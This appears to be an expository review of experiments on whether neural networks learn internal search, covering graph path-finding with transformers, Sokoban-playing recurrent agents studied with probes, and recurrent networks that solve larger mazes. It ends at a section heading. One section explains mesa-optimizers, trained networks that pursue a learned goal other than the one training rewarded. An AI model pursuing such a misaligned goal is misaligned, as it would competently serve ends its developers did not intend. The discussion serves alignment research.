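# Does scale produce learned search? Experiments on depth, width, repeated computation and training

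## What counts as learned search, and what the experiments vary

Learned search is a search procedure that a neural network acquires through training and carries out within its own computation. The network considers several possible continuations of a problem and picks one that reaches the goal. Chess engines have long done this with hand-written code. Researchers now train ordinary networks on mazes, paths through graphs, chess positions and box-pushing puzzles such as Sokoban, and examine whether they develop anything similar. A network can also score well with a heuristic, or shortcut, which is a rule that gets the answer from surface features without working through the possible continuations. Much of the experimental work goes into telling search and shortcuts apart. The rest varies the network's size, the number of times it repeats its internal steps, and its training, to see whether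 any of these changes replaces shortcuts with search.

### A graph with seven nodes

A graph consists of points (nodes) and lines between some of them (edges). For example, a graph might have seven nodes with arbitrary numbers as names. Two equally long branches leave the start, node 4. One runs 4–9–2–6 and the other runs 4–7–1–3. The goal is node 3. The network receives a shuffled list of the edges (1–3, 4–9, 2–6, 4–7, 9–2, 7–1) and the names of the start and the goal, and it must output the first node to move to.

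The list shows at once that the first move goes to 9 or 7. Nothing near the start favours either, because both nodes have exactly two edges, both branches have the same length, and the names and edge order are random. A rule that inspects only the start and its neighbours will therefore be right half the time.

Working back from the goal gives the answer. Node 3 appears in the edge 1–3, which leads to 1. Node 1 also appears in 7–1, which leads to 7. Node 7 also appears in 4–7, and 4 is the start, so the first move is 7. These three lookups have to happen in order, since each needs the result of the one before. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) train networks on graphs of this family and count exactly *m* sequential steps to trace back along a branch of *m* nodes. The last lookup only confirms that 7 touches the start. With branches of two nodes, a single lookup would already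 give the right answer, so Xu and colleagues leave that case out of their analysis.

Other kinds of search also solve this graph. A solver can start at node 4 and follow both branches side by side, which again takes three steps, but it must keep track of every branch at once, whether there are two or ten. It can also follow one branch to the end and, if the goal is not there, answer with the other. This elimination works well for two branches, but trying *k* branches one after another can take on the order of *k* × *m* steps.

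If the examples are not symmetric, for instance because the goal always sits on the longer branch, a network can use a heuristic instead of searching. Some shortcuts are harder to spot. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, trained a language-model-style network to write out the whole path, giving it the correct earlier nodes during training. Each node after the first is then the next neighbour of the one before it. The network learned that rule but did not learn to predict the first node, the only one that requires search.

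The difficulty of such a problem depends less on the distance to the goal than on how many steps it takes to rule out the wrong options. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) measures this with lookahead, the number of steps ahead a model must compute to choose the correct next move. Saparov and colleagues define it as the length of the path to the goal or of the longest path that shares only the start node with it, whichever is shorter. In the seven-node graph both lengths are three. If the wrong branch ended at node 9, one step would be enough to rule it out, and the lookahead would be one regardless of the length of the other branch. Saparov and colleagues found that graphs with randomly placed edges typically have a lookahead of only one or two, which makes them a poor test of search.

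### Layers, attention and repeated steps

A neural network turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by a table of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and then applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing negative values with zero. A forward pass is one run from input to output. Depth is the number of layers a signal passes through in a forward pass, and width is the size of the vector, or the number of channels in a network that works on images. Training starts from random parameter values, which depend on a number called the seed. Each training step runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error against the known answers and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

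Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (here, node names and separators) and keeps one vector for each. Its layers move information between tokens by attention. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. It multiplies the query of token *j* with the key of each token *i* to get a score, turns the scores into weights *w*, and adds the weighted sum of all the values *v* to token *j*. In the seven-node graph, a layer could match the goal, 3, with the edge that contains it and copy in the partner, 1. A later layer could do the same with 1. Each lookup that depends on an earlier lookup needs a later layer, so a transformer that traces one edge at a time doesn't have enough layers for long branches. A faster method is to store a set of reachable nodes in every node's vector. Each layer can then merge overlapping sets,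 so the reach may double from one layer to the next.

A recurrent network feeds its own earlier output back through the same parameters. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built game-playing agents this way. A stack of *D* modules processes the screen, and the whole stack runs *N* times, called ticks, on the same screen before the agent moves. If *f* is the stack, *i* the input and *s* the internal state, three ticks compute *f*(*f*(*f*(*s*, *i*), *i*), *i*). They call such an agent DRC(*D*, *N*), short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Layers are tied if they share the same parameters and untied if each has its own. A looped transformer applies one tied block of layers repeatedly.

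### Five quantities that rarely move alone

The experiments vary depth, width, ticks (steps of repeated computation), training compute (the total arithmetic spent on training) and training data. Most of these cannot be changed without also changing something else.

| Change | Parameters | Sequential steps in a forward pass | Arithmetic per forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| More untied layers | rise in proportion | rise | rises in proportion |
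| Greater width | rise roughly with the square | same | rises roughly with the square |
| More ticks, or more loops of tied layers | same | rise | rises in proportion |
| More training steps | same | same | same, but the training total rises |
| A different mix of training examples | same | same | same, unless the examples are longer |

If a network with more untied layers does better, the extra sequential steps, the extra parameters or both may have helped. Looping the same layers separates these effects because it adds steps without adding parameters. DRC(9,1), DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,9) all apply nine modules before each move, but they have nine, three and one sets of module weights respectively, and DRC(1,9) has the same number of parameters as DRC(1,1). Comparing DRC(3,3) with DRC(1,1) is harder to interpret because, according to Guez and colleagues, the larger agent has about 300,000 more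 parameters and needs about three times the computation, in addition to taking more steps.

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) compares recurrent and ordinary networks of equal effective depth, which is the number of layers a signal passes through, counting every repetition. For example, a network with one layer, ten repetitions of a four-layer block and three final layers has an effective depth of 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44. During training, the two kinds of network differ only in that the recurrent ones share weights between blocks. The comparison holds the number of sequential steps fixed, but it cannot also hold the number of parameters fixed, because sharing weights at the same width reduces the parameter count.

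Longer training can also mean more data, as it does for Saparov and colleagues, who generate fresh graphs throughout training. Guez and colleagues instead restricted some agents to 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 Sokoban levels and let training cycle through them, which separates the variety of the data from the length of the run. A large network also does more arithmetic on each example than a small one, so comparing networks on the same data is different from comparing them at the same compute. In one version of Saparov and colleagues' task, larger models learned from fewer examples but needed far more arithmetic in total. Comparisons between very different models can be even less controlled. Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer 100,000 training graphs but gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had already learned from a vast amount of text, only 100.

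The mix of training examples matters as well as their number. A curriculum combines or orders easy and hard instances so that the easy ones help the network learn the hard ones. If a larger model is also trained on a better curriculum, its gain over a smaller model may come from either the size or the curriculum.

### Representing, finding and extrapolating

Whether a network "can search" involves three questions: whether any setting of the parameters makes a network of that size carry out a search, whether training from a random start finds such a setting, and whether the learned procedure works on instances larger than those in the training data. Theorems about how many layers a task needs usually address only the first question. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove separate results about what a transformer can represent and what training produces,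 and the training result assumes suitably curated data.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that a network can be able to represent a reasoning procedure that training does not find. Their puzzles consist of facts about a person ("Alice is smart"), rules ("if smart and cautious, sad") and a question about whether another statement follows. The solver has to chain rules together until it reaches the statement or runs out of deductions. They first set the parameters of BERT, a transformer widely used for language tasks, by hand. One layer parses the text and each later layer carries out one round of deduction, so a BERT with *n* layers solves any of these puzzles that takes at most *n* − 2 steps. The hand-set network solved every puzzle of up to ten steps, which shows that BERT can represent the procedure.

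They then trained the same architecture in the usual way on true-or-false puzzles that take up to six steps, generated by two methods. One picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. The other first decides which statements should be true and then picks facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce every puzzle in the class. A model trained on puzzles from the first method answered 95.5% of that method's six-step test puzzles correctly, but only 57.3% of the second method's. When a model was trained on puzzles from both methods, a slight change to the generator still reduced its accuracy on six-step puzzles to 55.2%.

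Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to statistical regularities. The simplest involves the number of rules in a puzzle. Adding a rule never makes a provable statement unprovable, so puzzles with many rules tend to have the answer "true". In the first data set, "true" was the more likely answer once a puzzle had more than 40 rules. A network can use this pattern to predict answers without deducing anything. Because the pattern follows from logic itself, collecting data more carefully would not remove it.

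Extrapolation can fail even when a network does follow edges. Suppose every training graph has branches of three nodes. A network could then learn to go back exactly two edges from the goal and output the node there. On branches of four nodes, the same rule outputs the second node of the correct branch instead of the first. A fully general procedure can also fail if the larger instance takes more steps than the network has layers. A recurrent network can repeat its computation to get more steps, and Schwarzschild and colleagues train on mazes of 9 × 9 cells and test on 13 × 13 with extra repetitions. Failure on larger instances is therefore weaker evidence against search if the network had too few steps to finish.

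### Mesa-optimizers, and what passes for evidence

People who worry about mesa-optimizers follow these experiments. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that fits this description, and the worry is that its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it may navigate just as competently to red objects that are not doors. The agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal, which makes the error more dangerous than plain incompetence. Hubinger and colleagues expect larger capacity and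 recurrence, among other conditions, to make mesa-optimizers more likely, so experiments on scale bear directly on part of their argument. But a maze network usually takes its goal from the input, so finding that it searches would not show whether networks form objectives of their own.

Researchers accept several kinds of evidence for search, some stronger than others. The most basic is success on a task without shortcuts, like the symmetrical branches above, although designers can remove only the shortcuts they think of. Success on instances larger than those in training rules out more, because memorized patterns seldom work on them. Guez and colleagues judge planning by behaviour alone. They look for good performance on unfamiliar layouts, efficient learning from limited data, and gains from thinking steps, the extra computation that a trained network gets before it must act. Such gains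 show that the network refines its answer over time, but not that it compares alternatives. The recurrent networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues also improve with extra repetitions when they compute running sums of bits, a task with no alternatives to compare. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, so behaviour cannot settle whether a network is one. Internal evidence comes closest to meeting their definition. Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights in trained transformers and recorded which alterations affected the result. They counted an input as explained only if an unbroken chain of merging operations connected every node on the correct path to the final output, and they used an untrained network as the control. They allow that other algorithms or heuristics may operate alongside the merging on some inputs.

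## Sokoban agents with more layers and more ticks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled room until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves, which is why the game is a popular test of planning.

Guez and colleagues generated their levels with a program and released them in three sets under the name Boxoban. Each level has 10 × 10 squares, including an outer wall, with four boxes and four targets. The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels. For the medium set, they trained a DRC(1,1), wiped its memory at every step, and kept only the levels it could not solve in ten attempts. The hard set has 3,332 levels that a stronger DRC(3,3) failed in the same way. Because a small network without memory fails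 on the medium levels, they are a natural place to look for gains from extra computation.

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, adjusting their parameters to make moves that led to high rewards more likely. They earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. An episode lasted at most 120 steps. The method is model-free, so the agent has no separate model of the game in which to try out moves before making them. If it works out consequences in advance, it has to do so inside the network.

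### A memory shaped like the board

The DRC consists of ConvLSTMs, recurrent modules whose memory has the same layout as the board. Two small layers first turn the picture of the level into a 10 × 10 grid *i* with 32 numbers, or channels, for each square. Every module keeps two grids of the same size, a memory *c* and an output *h*. In one tick it replaces them with

*c*′ = *F* · *c* + *I* · tanh(*a*)

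*h*′ = *O* · tanh(*c*′)

The term *a* is a candidate for new content, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. *F*, *I* and *O* are gates, with a value between 0 and 1 for every square and channel. *F* sets how much of the old memory the module keeps, *I* how much new content it adds, and *O* how much of the result it passes on. The module computes the candidate and the gates from the encoded level, its output in the previous tick and the current output of the module below. The lowest module has none below it, so it uses the top module's output from the previous tick.

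These calculations are convolutions, so the result for each square depends only on that square and its eight neighbours. Each module also receives a summary of the whole board, but otherwise information about a wall or a box travels only one square per module application. Agents without the summary learned more slowly at first but reached the same final score.

The first of a move's *N* ticks starts from the state left by the previous move, so even an agent with one tick per move can continue a computation across moves. Hubinger and colleagues count this kind of statefulness among the conditions that favour mesa-optimizers. After the last tick, two final layers turn the top module's output into a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward.

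### Layers against ticks

Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with six other designs on the unfiltered test levels. The CNN is an ordinary convolutional network, and the ResNet is a deeper one whose blocks add their outputs to their inputs. Neither has a memory. The flat LSTM has three modules and three ticks like DRC(3,3), but it compresses the board into a single list of numbers, which loses the layout. The other three have planning built into their architecture. I2A predicts future screens with a learned model of the game, ATreeC arranges its computation as a search tree, and VIN repeats an update that spreads estimated value from square to square.

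| Agent | Levels solved after 20 million training steps | Levels solved after 1 billion training steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | 12% | 56% |

The ResNet failed four times as many levels as DRC(3,3), despite applying 27 convolutional layers before each move, compared with nine module applications in DRC(3,3). Unlike DRC(3,3), it carries no memory from one move to the next. The flat LSTM has a memory and repeats its computation, but it did far worse than both, so recurrence alone is not enough.

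To separate the effects of layers and ticks, Guez and colleagues then compared DRC(9,1), DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,9). On unfiltered levels, DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but reached a similar final score, while DRC(1,9) did worse than both. They published learning curves for this comparison but no final percentages. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) later reported that, after 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%.

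Why did repetition without stacking do worse? One reason may be the number of parameters. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, rebuilt the agents and counted 1,285,125 parameters in DRC(3,3) and 987,525 in DRC(1,1). Two extra modules account for the difference, so each module has about 150,000 parameters and the rest belong to the encoder and the output layers. DRC(1,9) therefore does all its recurrent work with about 150,000 parameters, while DRC(9,1) has about 1.3 million for the same number of steps. (The totals that Guez and colleagues printed are higher. Taufeeque and colleagues learned from them that some are typographical errors, but the difference between the two agents is nearly the same in both counts.)

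Memory is another possible reason. Each module stores 32 channels per square, so DRC(1,9) has 32, DRC(3,3) has 96 and DRC(9,1) has 288. Stacking also lets different modules do different jobs, whereas a single module has to apply the same operation at every tick. Bush and colleagues found such a division of labour in DRC(9,1), where the routes of the boxes appear most clearly in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's own path in layers 8 and 9. None of these experiments varied parameters and memory separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

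The comparison between DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) is more favourable to repetition. On unfiltered levels, three modules used three times did as well as nine separate modules and learned faster. The extra weights helped on harder levels. When Guez and colleagues trained both agents on the medium set for a billion steps, DRC(9,1) solved 94% of levels and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%. Repetition can thus replace many parameters, but how many depends on the difficulty of the levels. The later experiments with the Looped Actor return to this trade-off.

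DRC(9,1) also solved 80% of the hard levels without a programmed search, in less than 48 minutes of evaluation. A hand-written tree search that used the smaller DRC(1,1) to suggest moves solved 94% but took ten hours, more than twelve times as long.

### Fewer training levels and more boxes

A network that memorizes solutions should do much better on its training levels than on new ones. To test for memorization, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 unfiltered levels and measured the generalization gap, the share of training levels solved minus the share of test levels solved. With 10,000 levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). The larger network generalized better with all three training sets.

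This goes against the usual expectation that a larger network overfits more when data are scarce. The extra ticks and modules may have let DRC(3,3) learn a procedure that also works on new boards. But the two agents differ in several ways at once, so the result does not show which difference was responsible. Guez and colleagues found the same pattern in Boxworld, a game about opening boxes in the right order, and when they trained the networks to imitate an expert instead of learning from rewards. In the imitation experiment, the two networks had similar training errors on small data sets, but DRC(3,3) did better on the test levels.

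Both networks solved a smaller share of their training levels when trained on only 1,000. Guez and colleagues attribute this to exploration. A large set contains some easy levels, which give the agent early successes and so act as a natural curriculum. An agent that never solves a level gets little reward to learn from, however much capacity it has.

After training on levels with four boxes, DRC(3,3) still solved over 90% of levels with seven boxes, a drop of 3.5 percentage points. DRC(1,1) dropped 18.5 points, to below 80%. In earlier work, I2A, which has a built-in model of the game, lost 34% in the same test.

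### Extra steps before the first move

Guez and colleagues gave a trained agent thinking steps by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The screen does not change during these steps, so the network runs more ticks on the same input. Five DRC networks solved about 5% more medium levels this way, while a flat LSTM showed no such improvement.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels for two billion steps. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, and more than 16 steps slightly reduced the gain. With six thinking steps, the agent solved 6.87% of levels that it had failed before, but it failed 2.23% that it had solved, which an ideal search would not do when given more time.

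The gain seems to come from avoiding hasty pushes. On the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without that time. Six thinking steps prevented this. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions.

In some levels, the agent also gains thinking time by walking in a circle back to its starting square without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. Giving the agent six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that were penalized less for standing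 still than for moving. These agents stood still more often and walked in circles less, while the combined number of standing and circling steps per level stayed roughly constant. Training therefore seems to reward the delay itself, though a few cycles may be accidents.

Longer training mostly improved the agent's ordinary play rather than its use of extra thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues defined the planning effect as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of this effect appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It grew a little until about 200 million steps, then levelled off on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Without thinking steps, the agent's success rate on medium levels kept rising, from 47.9% after 100 million training steps to 76.6% after two billion. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network learned better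 heuristics for when to delay.

In experiments by Bush and colleagues, five thinking steps let DRC(9,1) solve an additional 5.3% of medium levels, but DRC(1,9) only 0.8%. Those steps gave DRC(1,9) 45 more ticks and hardly helped, so it probably wasn't held back by too few sequential steps. Limits on its parameters or memory are a more likely cause.

### Plans that a probe can read

Better scores and gains from thinking time could arise without search. A network could apply local rules at every square, for example to mark squares from which a box can never reach a target, and spread the results across the board. The results would spread further with each tick, so more ticks would give better moves, but the network would never consider a possible sequence of moves. Two groups have looked inside the DRC to see whether it does more than this.

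Bush and colleagues examined a DRC(3,3) that solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels after 250 million training steps. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activations. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". These moves are in the future, so a probe can only predict them if the network has already computed something about what it will do later.

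The probes scored far above a baseline that was given only the corresponding square of the level. For upward pushes, the probe on the second layer reached an F1 score of 0.91, while the baseline scored zero. F1 combines missed cases with false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The probes read only 32 numbers at a single square and had 160 parameters, so they had little capacity to compute the future themselves.

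A probe can find information that a network does not use. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plan in the agent's memory and watched what the agent did. They built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed the box along it in 56% to 81%. With patterns from random probes, the rates were 28% to 34% and 4% to 32%, respectively.

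The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several routes growing at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, in which two searches start from opposite ends and meet in the middle. If a direct route was blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the level had begun, the plan changed to go around it.

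They also designed levels where an obvious first push closes off a corridor with another box at its far end, so the agent has to account for the far end before it pushes. With a corridor of two squares, the agent solved at least half of these levels without any thinking steps. With a corridor of 14 squares, it needed three thinking steps to do so. The probes showed the planned path growing backward from the far box until it reached the entrance, after which the agent changed its first push. This links the extra time to a computation that extends step by step over a distance, which a general improvement in scores could not show.

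Plans formed early in training. Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million steps for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each saved version. The probe scores rose while the agent was beginning to benefit from thinking steps. This correlation does not prove that one caused the other, but the plans and the gain are probably related. The timing also agrees with the 70 million steps that Taufeeque and colleagues measured on a different training run.

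Appendices to the same work show that both DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) contain plans that improve during thinking steps, and that changing the plans changes what the agents do. DRC(9,1) takes more moves to complete a plan than the versions with several ticks. Probes also find planned moves in a 24-block ResNet. Their predictions of box movements improve until about block 10, and their predictions of the agent's own path improve until about block 16. Taufeeque and colleagues report similar results for a ResNet and for DRC(1,1). Their DRC(1,1) plans mostly a short way ahead. Their ResNet plans far ahead but computes a new plan at every move, so the plan does not improve from one move to the next. A network can therefore represent a plan without repeated computation, but repetition allows it to keep improving the plan.

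### Does the network compare plans?

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They confirmed that the DRC represents a plan and acts on it. A probe on their agent predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. But they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

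One reason is that they could not find where the network scores its plans. They trained probes to predict the agent's estimate of future reward. Probes that read the whole board were almost perfect, but probably because they could count the squares that the agent was going to visit. Probes that read single squares did worse, and visual inspection revealed no separate values for competing plans. The number of thinking steps that a level required also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. Neither finding is decisive, because the network could store values in a form that the probes cannot read, or search with a different heuristic from the one used in A*.

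Their interventions also had weaker effects than those of Bush and colleagues. On 24,000 positions from hard levels, changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases on average, while changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7.1%. The box figure rises to 82.5% if a position counts as a success when at least one alternative direction that does not trap the box takes effect. The network often did not make pushes that would have trapped a box, and it usually returned to a better plan after the interventions stopped. Something in the network therefore corrects bad plans, even if it does not do so by comparing scores.

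Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Suppose a network extends a route, drops it when it meets a wall and extends another until one reaches the target. This is search in the broad sense, because the network considers several continuations and picks one that reaches the goal. The narrower definition also requires ranking the alternatives, which this network does not do. The examples in which Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route are consistent with this behavior. In two of the five examples they published, the network's plan did not change. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones.

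Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the procedure generalizes to larger boards. The output layers of the DRC accept only 10 × 10 boards, so they replaced them with probes that work on any size. Without retraining, the modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were longer than ten squares in both directions, some with three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels. One level required 128 thinking steps. On simple zig-zag levels, where the agent has to push boxes through a series of long lanes, it solved every board up to 15 × 15 and failed on every larger one, no matter how many thinking steps it received. A search that could continue as long as necessary would not stop at a fixed size, so the learned procedure seems to have a limited range.

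Sokoban may also be an unusually easy environment for learning to plan. The boxes and targets are two obvious places to start a search, and each position in a DRC's grid-shaped memory corresponds to a square on the board. Bush and colleagues give the two starting points as the reason bidirectional planning emerged, and they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

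## Recurrent networks trained on small mazes and tested on larger ones

The Sokoban agents accept boards of only one size, so testing them on larger boards meant replacing their output layers. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoided this problem by building maze networks entirely from convolutions. These networks give a separate answer for every square, so the same parameters work on a maze of any size. They could be trained on small mazes, then run on larger ones for more ticks.

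### The easy-to-hard test

The maze task comes from *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021), which introduced 60,000 mazes at each of three sizes, 9 × 9, 11 × 11 and 13 × 13 squares. The input is a picture with black walls, white corridors and two coloured squares for the start and the goal. The network has to mark the route between them, and a maze counts as solved only if every pixel is right.

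Maze sizes include the walls, so a 9 × 9 maze has 5 × 5 cells and a 13 × 13 maze has 7 × 7, about twice as many. The generator starts with walls around every cell, then moves randomly through the grid and removes a wall whenever it enters a new cell. The finished maze has no loops, so exactly one route connects any two cells.

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 50,000 of the 9 × 9 mazes and tested on 10,000 of the 13 × 13 mazes. One tick is a pass through the recurrent network's four-layer block, and the feed-forward network uses untied blocks instead. At equal depth, the recurrent network solved more of the larger mazes:

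| Ticks | Effective depth | Recurrent network | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 layers | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 24 layers | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| 6 | 28 layers | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| 8 | 36 layers | 23.0% | 17.7% |
| 10 | 44 layers | 29.7% | 22.5% |

Both kinds of network solved more than 97% of new mazes of the size they had trained on, whether 9 × 9 or 13 × 13. The feed-forward networks can therefore learn to solve the larger mazes, but what they learn from small ones doesn't carry over well.

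The gap between the two columns is modest, and extra ticks made a bigger difference. A recurrent network trained with 20 ticks solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes, and more than 70% with five more ticks. A feed-forward network cannot run for extra ticks, and training a deeper one did not make up for this on a simpler task, computing running sums of bits. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feed-forward networks of 132, 264 and 528 layers on 32-bit strings. The best, which was not the deepest, solved 53% of 40-bit strings, while recurrent networks passed 90% with extra ticks.

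The recurrent networks might do better only because they have access to more of the maze. Each convolution carries information only one square further, so a shallow network may never connect the start with the goal. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this explanation with dilated filters, which sample squares further apart and so cover a wider area without adding layers or parameters. Both the recurrent and feed-forward networks improved, but the gap between them grew. At 36 layers, the recurrent network solved 50.5% of the larger mazes and the feed-forward network solved 26.5%.

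### Why too many ticks ruined the answer

In one maze that Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrate, the network had marked two routes from one of the coloured squares by the fourth tick and had the exact solution by the seventh. Two ticks later, a few pixels had flipped and the answer was wrong again. Their accuracy figures only partly reflect this problem, because they took the answer from whichever tick the network was most confident about.

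*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this failure overthinking and gives two reasons for it. First, the original network receives the maze only once, before the first tick, so it has to preserve the maze in its features, the grid of numbers that it passes from tick to tick. Each tick can distort these numbers slightly, and the distortions accumulate over hundreds of ticks. Second, always training with the same number of ticks lets a network learn operations that work only at a particular tick, such as a clean-up step on the last one. Nothing then keeps the answer intact when the network runs for more ticks.

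Their remedy for the lost maze is called recall. If *φ* stands for the features, *x* for the maze and *r* for the repeated block, the original network computes

*φ*ₜ = *r*(*φ*ₜ₋₁)

and the network with recall computes

*φ*ₜ = *r*([*φ*ₜ₋₁, *x*])

where the square brackets mean that the maze is stacked onto the features as additional channels. One extra convolution in each tick merges the two.

The other remedy, progressive loss, changes the training. The network normally runs for *m* = 30 ticks, and training reduces the error of its final answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second run for each batch of mazes. They draw a random number *n* between 0 and 29 and a random number *k* between 1 and 30 − *n*. The network runs for *n* ticks, then for *k* more, and training adjusts the parameters only for their effect during the last *k*. With *n* = 12 and *k* = 7, for example, the network has seven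 ticks to turn a half-finished state into a solution. Because the starting point varies, it has to learn an operation that makes progress from any of them. The total error is

(1 − *α*) × error after the full run + *α* × error after the random run

For mazes, an *α* of only 0.01 worked best.

| Network, trained on 9 × 9 mazes | Best accuracy on 13 × 13 | Best accuracy on 59 × 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 38.2% | 0% |
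| Recurrent | 85.6% (tick 40) | 0% |
| Recurrent with progressive loss | 86.1% (tick 38) | 0% |
| Recurrent with recall | 99.9% (tick 94) | 82.7% (tick 999) |
| Recurrent with both | 99.9% (tick 70) | 97.3% (tick 984) |

No network without recall solved any 59 × 59 mazes. Progressive loss helped only in combination with recall, where it also reduced the reported spread between runs from 15.1 percentage points to 0.7. These figures exclude networks that solved less than 99% of their training mazes. This removed one in five of the maze networks with recall, so results still depend on the random seed.

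Besides preventing forgetting, recall helps networks correct their answers. Bansal and colleagues ran networks on one maze for 50 ticks, then replaced their features with those from a different maze. Networks without recall never recovered. The network with both remedies returned to the maze in its input and solved it in about 29 ticks on average. When the researchers moved the end of a maze two steps closer to the start after 50 ticks, the networks with recall corrected the route within a few ticks. These networks seem to keep checking their answer against the maze instead of carrying out a fixed sequence of steps.

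With both remedies, a network solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 × 201 squares in 2,000 ticks, the equivalent of about 10,000 layers. These mazes have around 400 times as many cells as those in training. In 20 of the 26 failures, only one of the 166,464 pixels was wrong, and no failure had more than seven wrong pixels. Bansal and colleagues also show one solved maze of 801 × 801 squares. They report 20,000 ticks for it in one place and 10,000 in another, but their figure of 100,004 layers matches only the higher number.

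Generalizing to much larger mazes depends on details of training. Bansal and colleagues also tried weighting the error at later ticks more heavily, to push the network towards quick solutions. Networks trained this way solved 93.8% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 mazes. *DART* (2026) attributes the difficulty of easy-to-hard generalization to a severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions. A loop-free maze, for instance, has one correct answer and an enormous number of wrong ones. *DART* also leaves the recurrent architecture unchanged.

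### Solving a maze by filling its dead ends

A network that solves a maze 400 times larger than any in training has not memorized routes. But it need not search for them either. Consider a small maze in which # is a wall, S the start, G the goal and every other letter an open square:

```
S A B C G
# D # # #
J E F H #
```

Dead-end filling applies one rule to all squares at once. Any open square other than S or G that touches at most one other open square becomes a wall. In the first round, J touches only E and H touches only F, so both become walls. F then touches only E, so the second round fills it. The third round fills E and the fourth fills D. Nothing changes after that, and the remaining open squares, S, A, B, C and G, are the solution.

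Dead-end filling decides whether to remove a square using only that square and its immediate neighbours, which is the area a small convolution covers. It never follows a route or compares two of them. At A, where the corridor splits, a searcher would have to find out whether B or D leads to the goal. Dead-end filling removes D because everything behind it has already been filled in, and keeps B because it still touches two open squares. Larger mazes need more rounds because the number depends on the length of the longest dead-end branch. A recurrent network that learned this rule would therefore improve with extra ticks and extrapolate to huge mazes, as the networks of Bansal and colleagues do.

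The rule works only because there is one route. If the wall between C and H becomes an open square, K, the first round still fills J, but D, E, F, H and K now each touch two open squares, so the rule stops. It leaves both the four-move direct route and the eight-move detour through D and K. Choosing between them requires comparing their lengths, which the rule cannot do.

### Larger mazes, loops and different starting points

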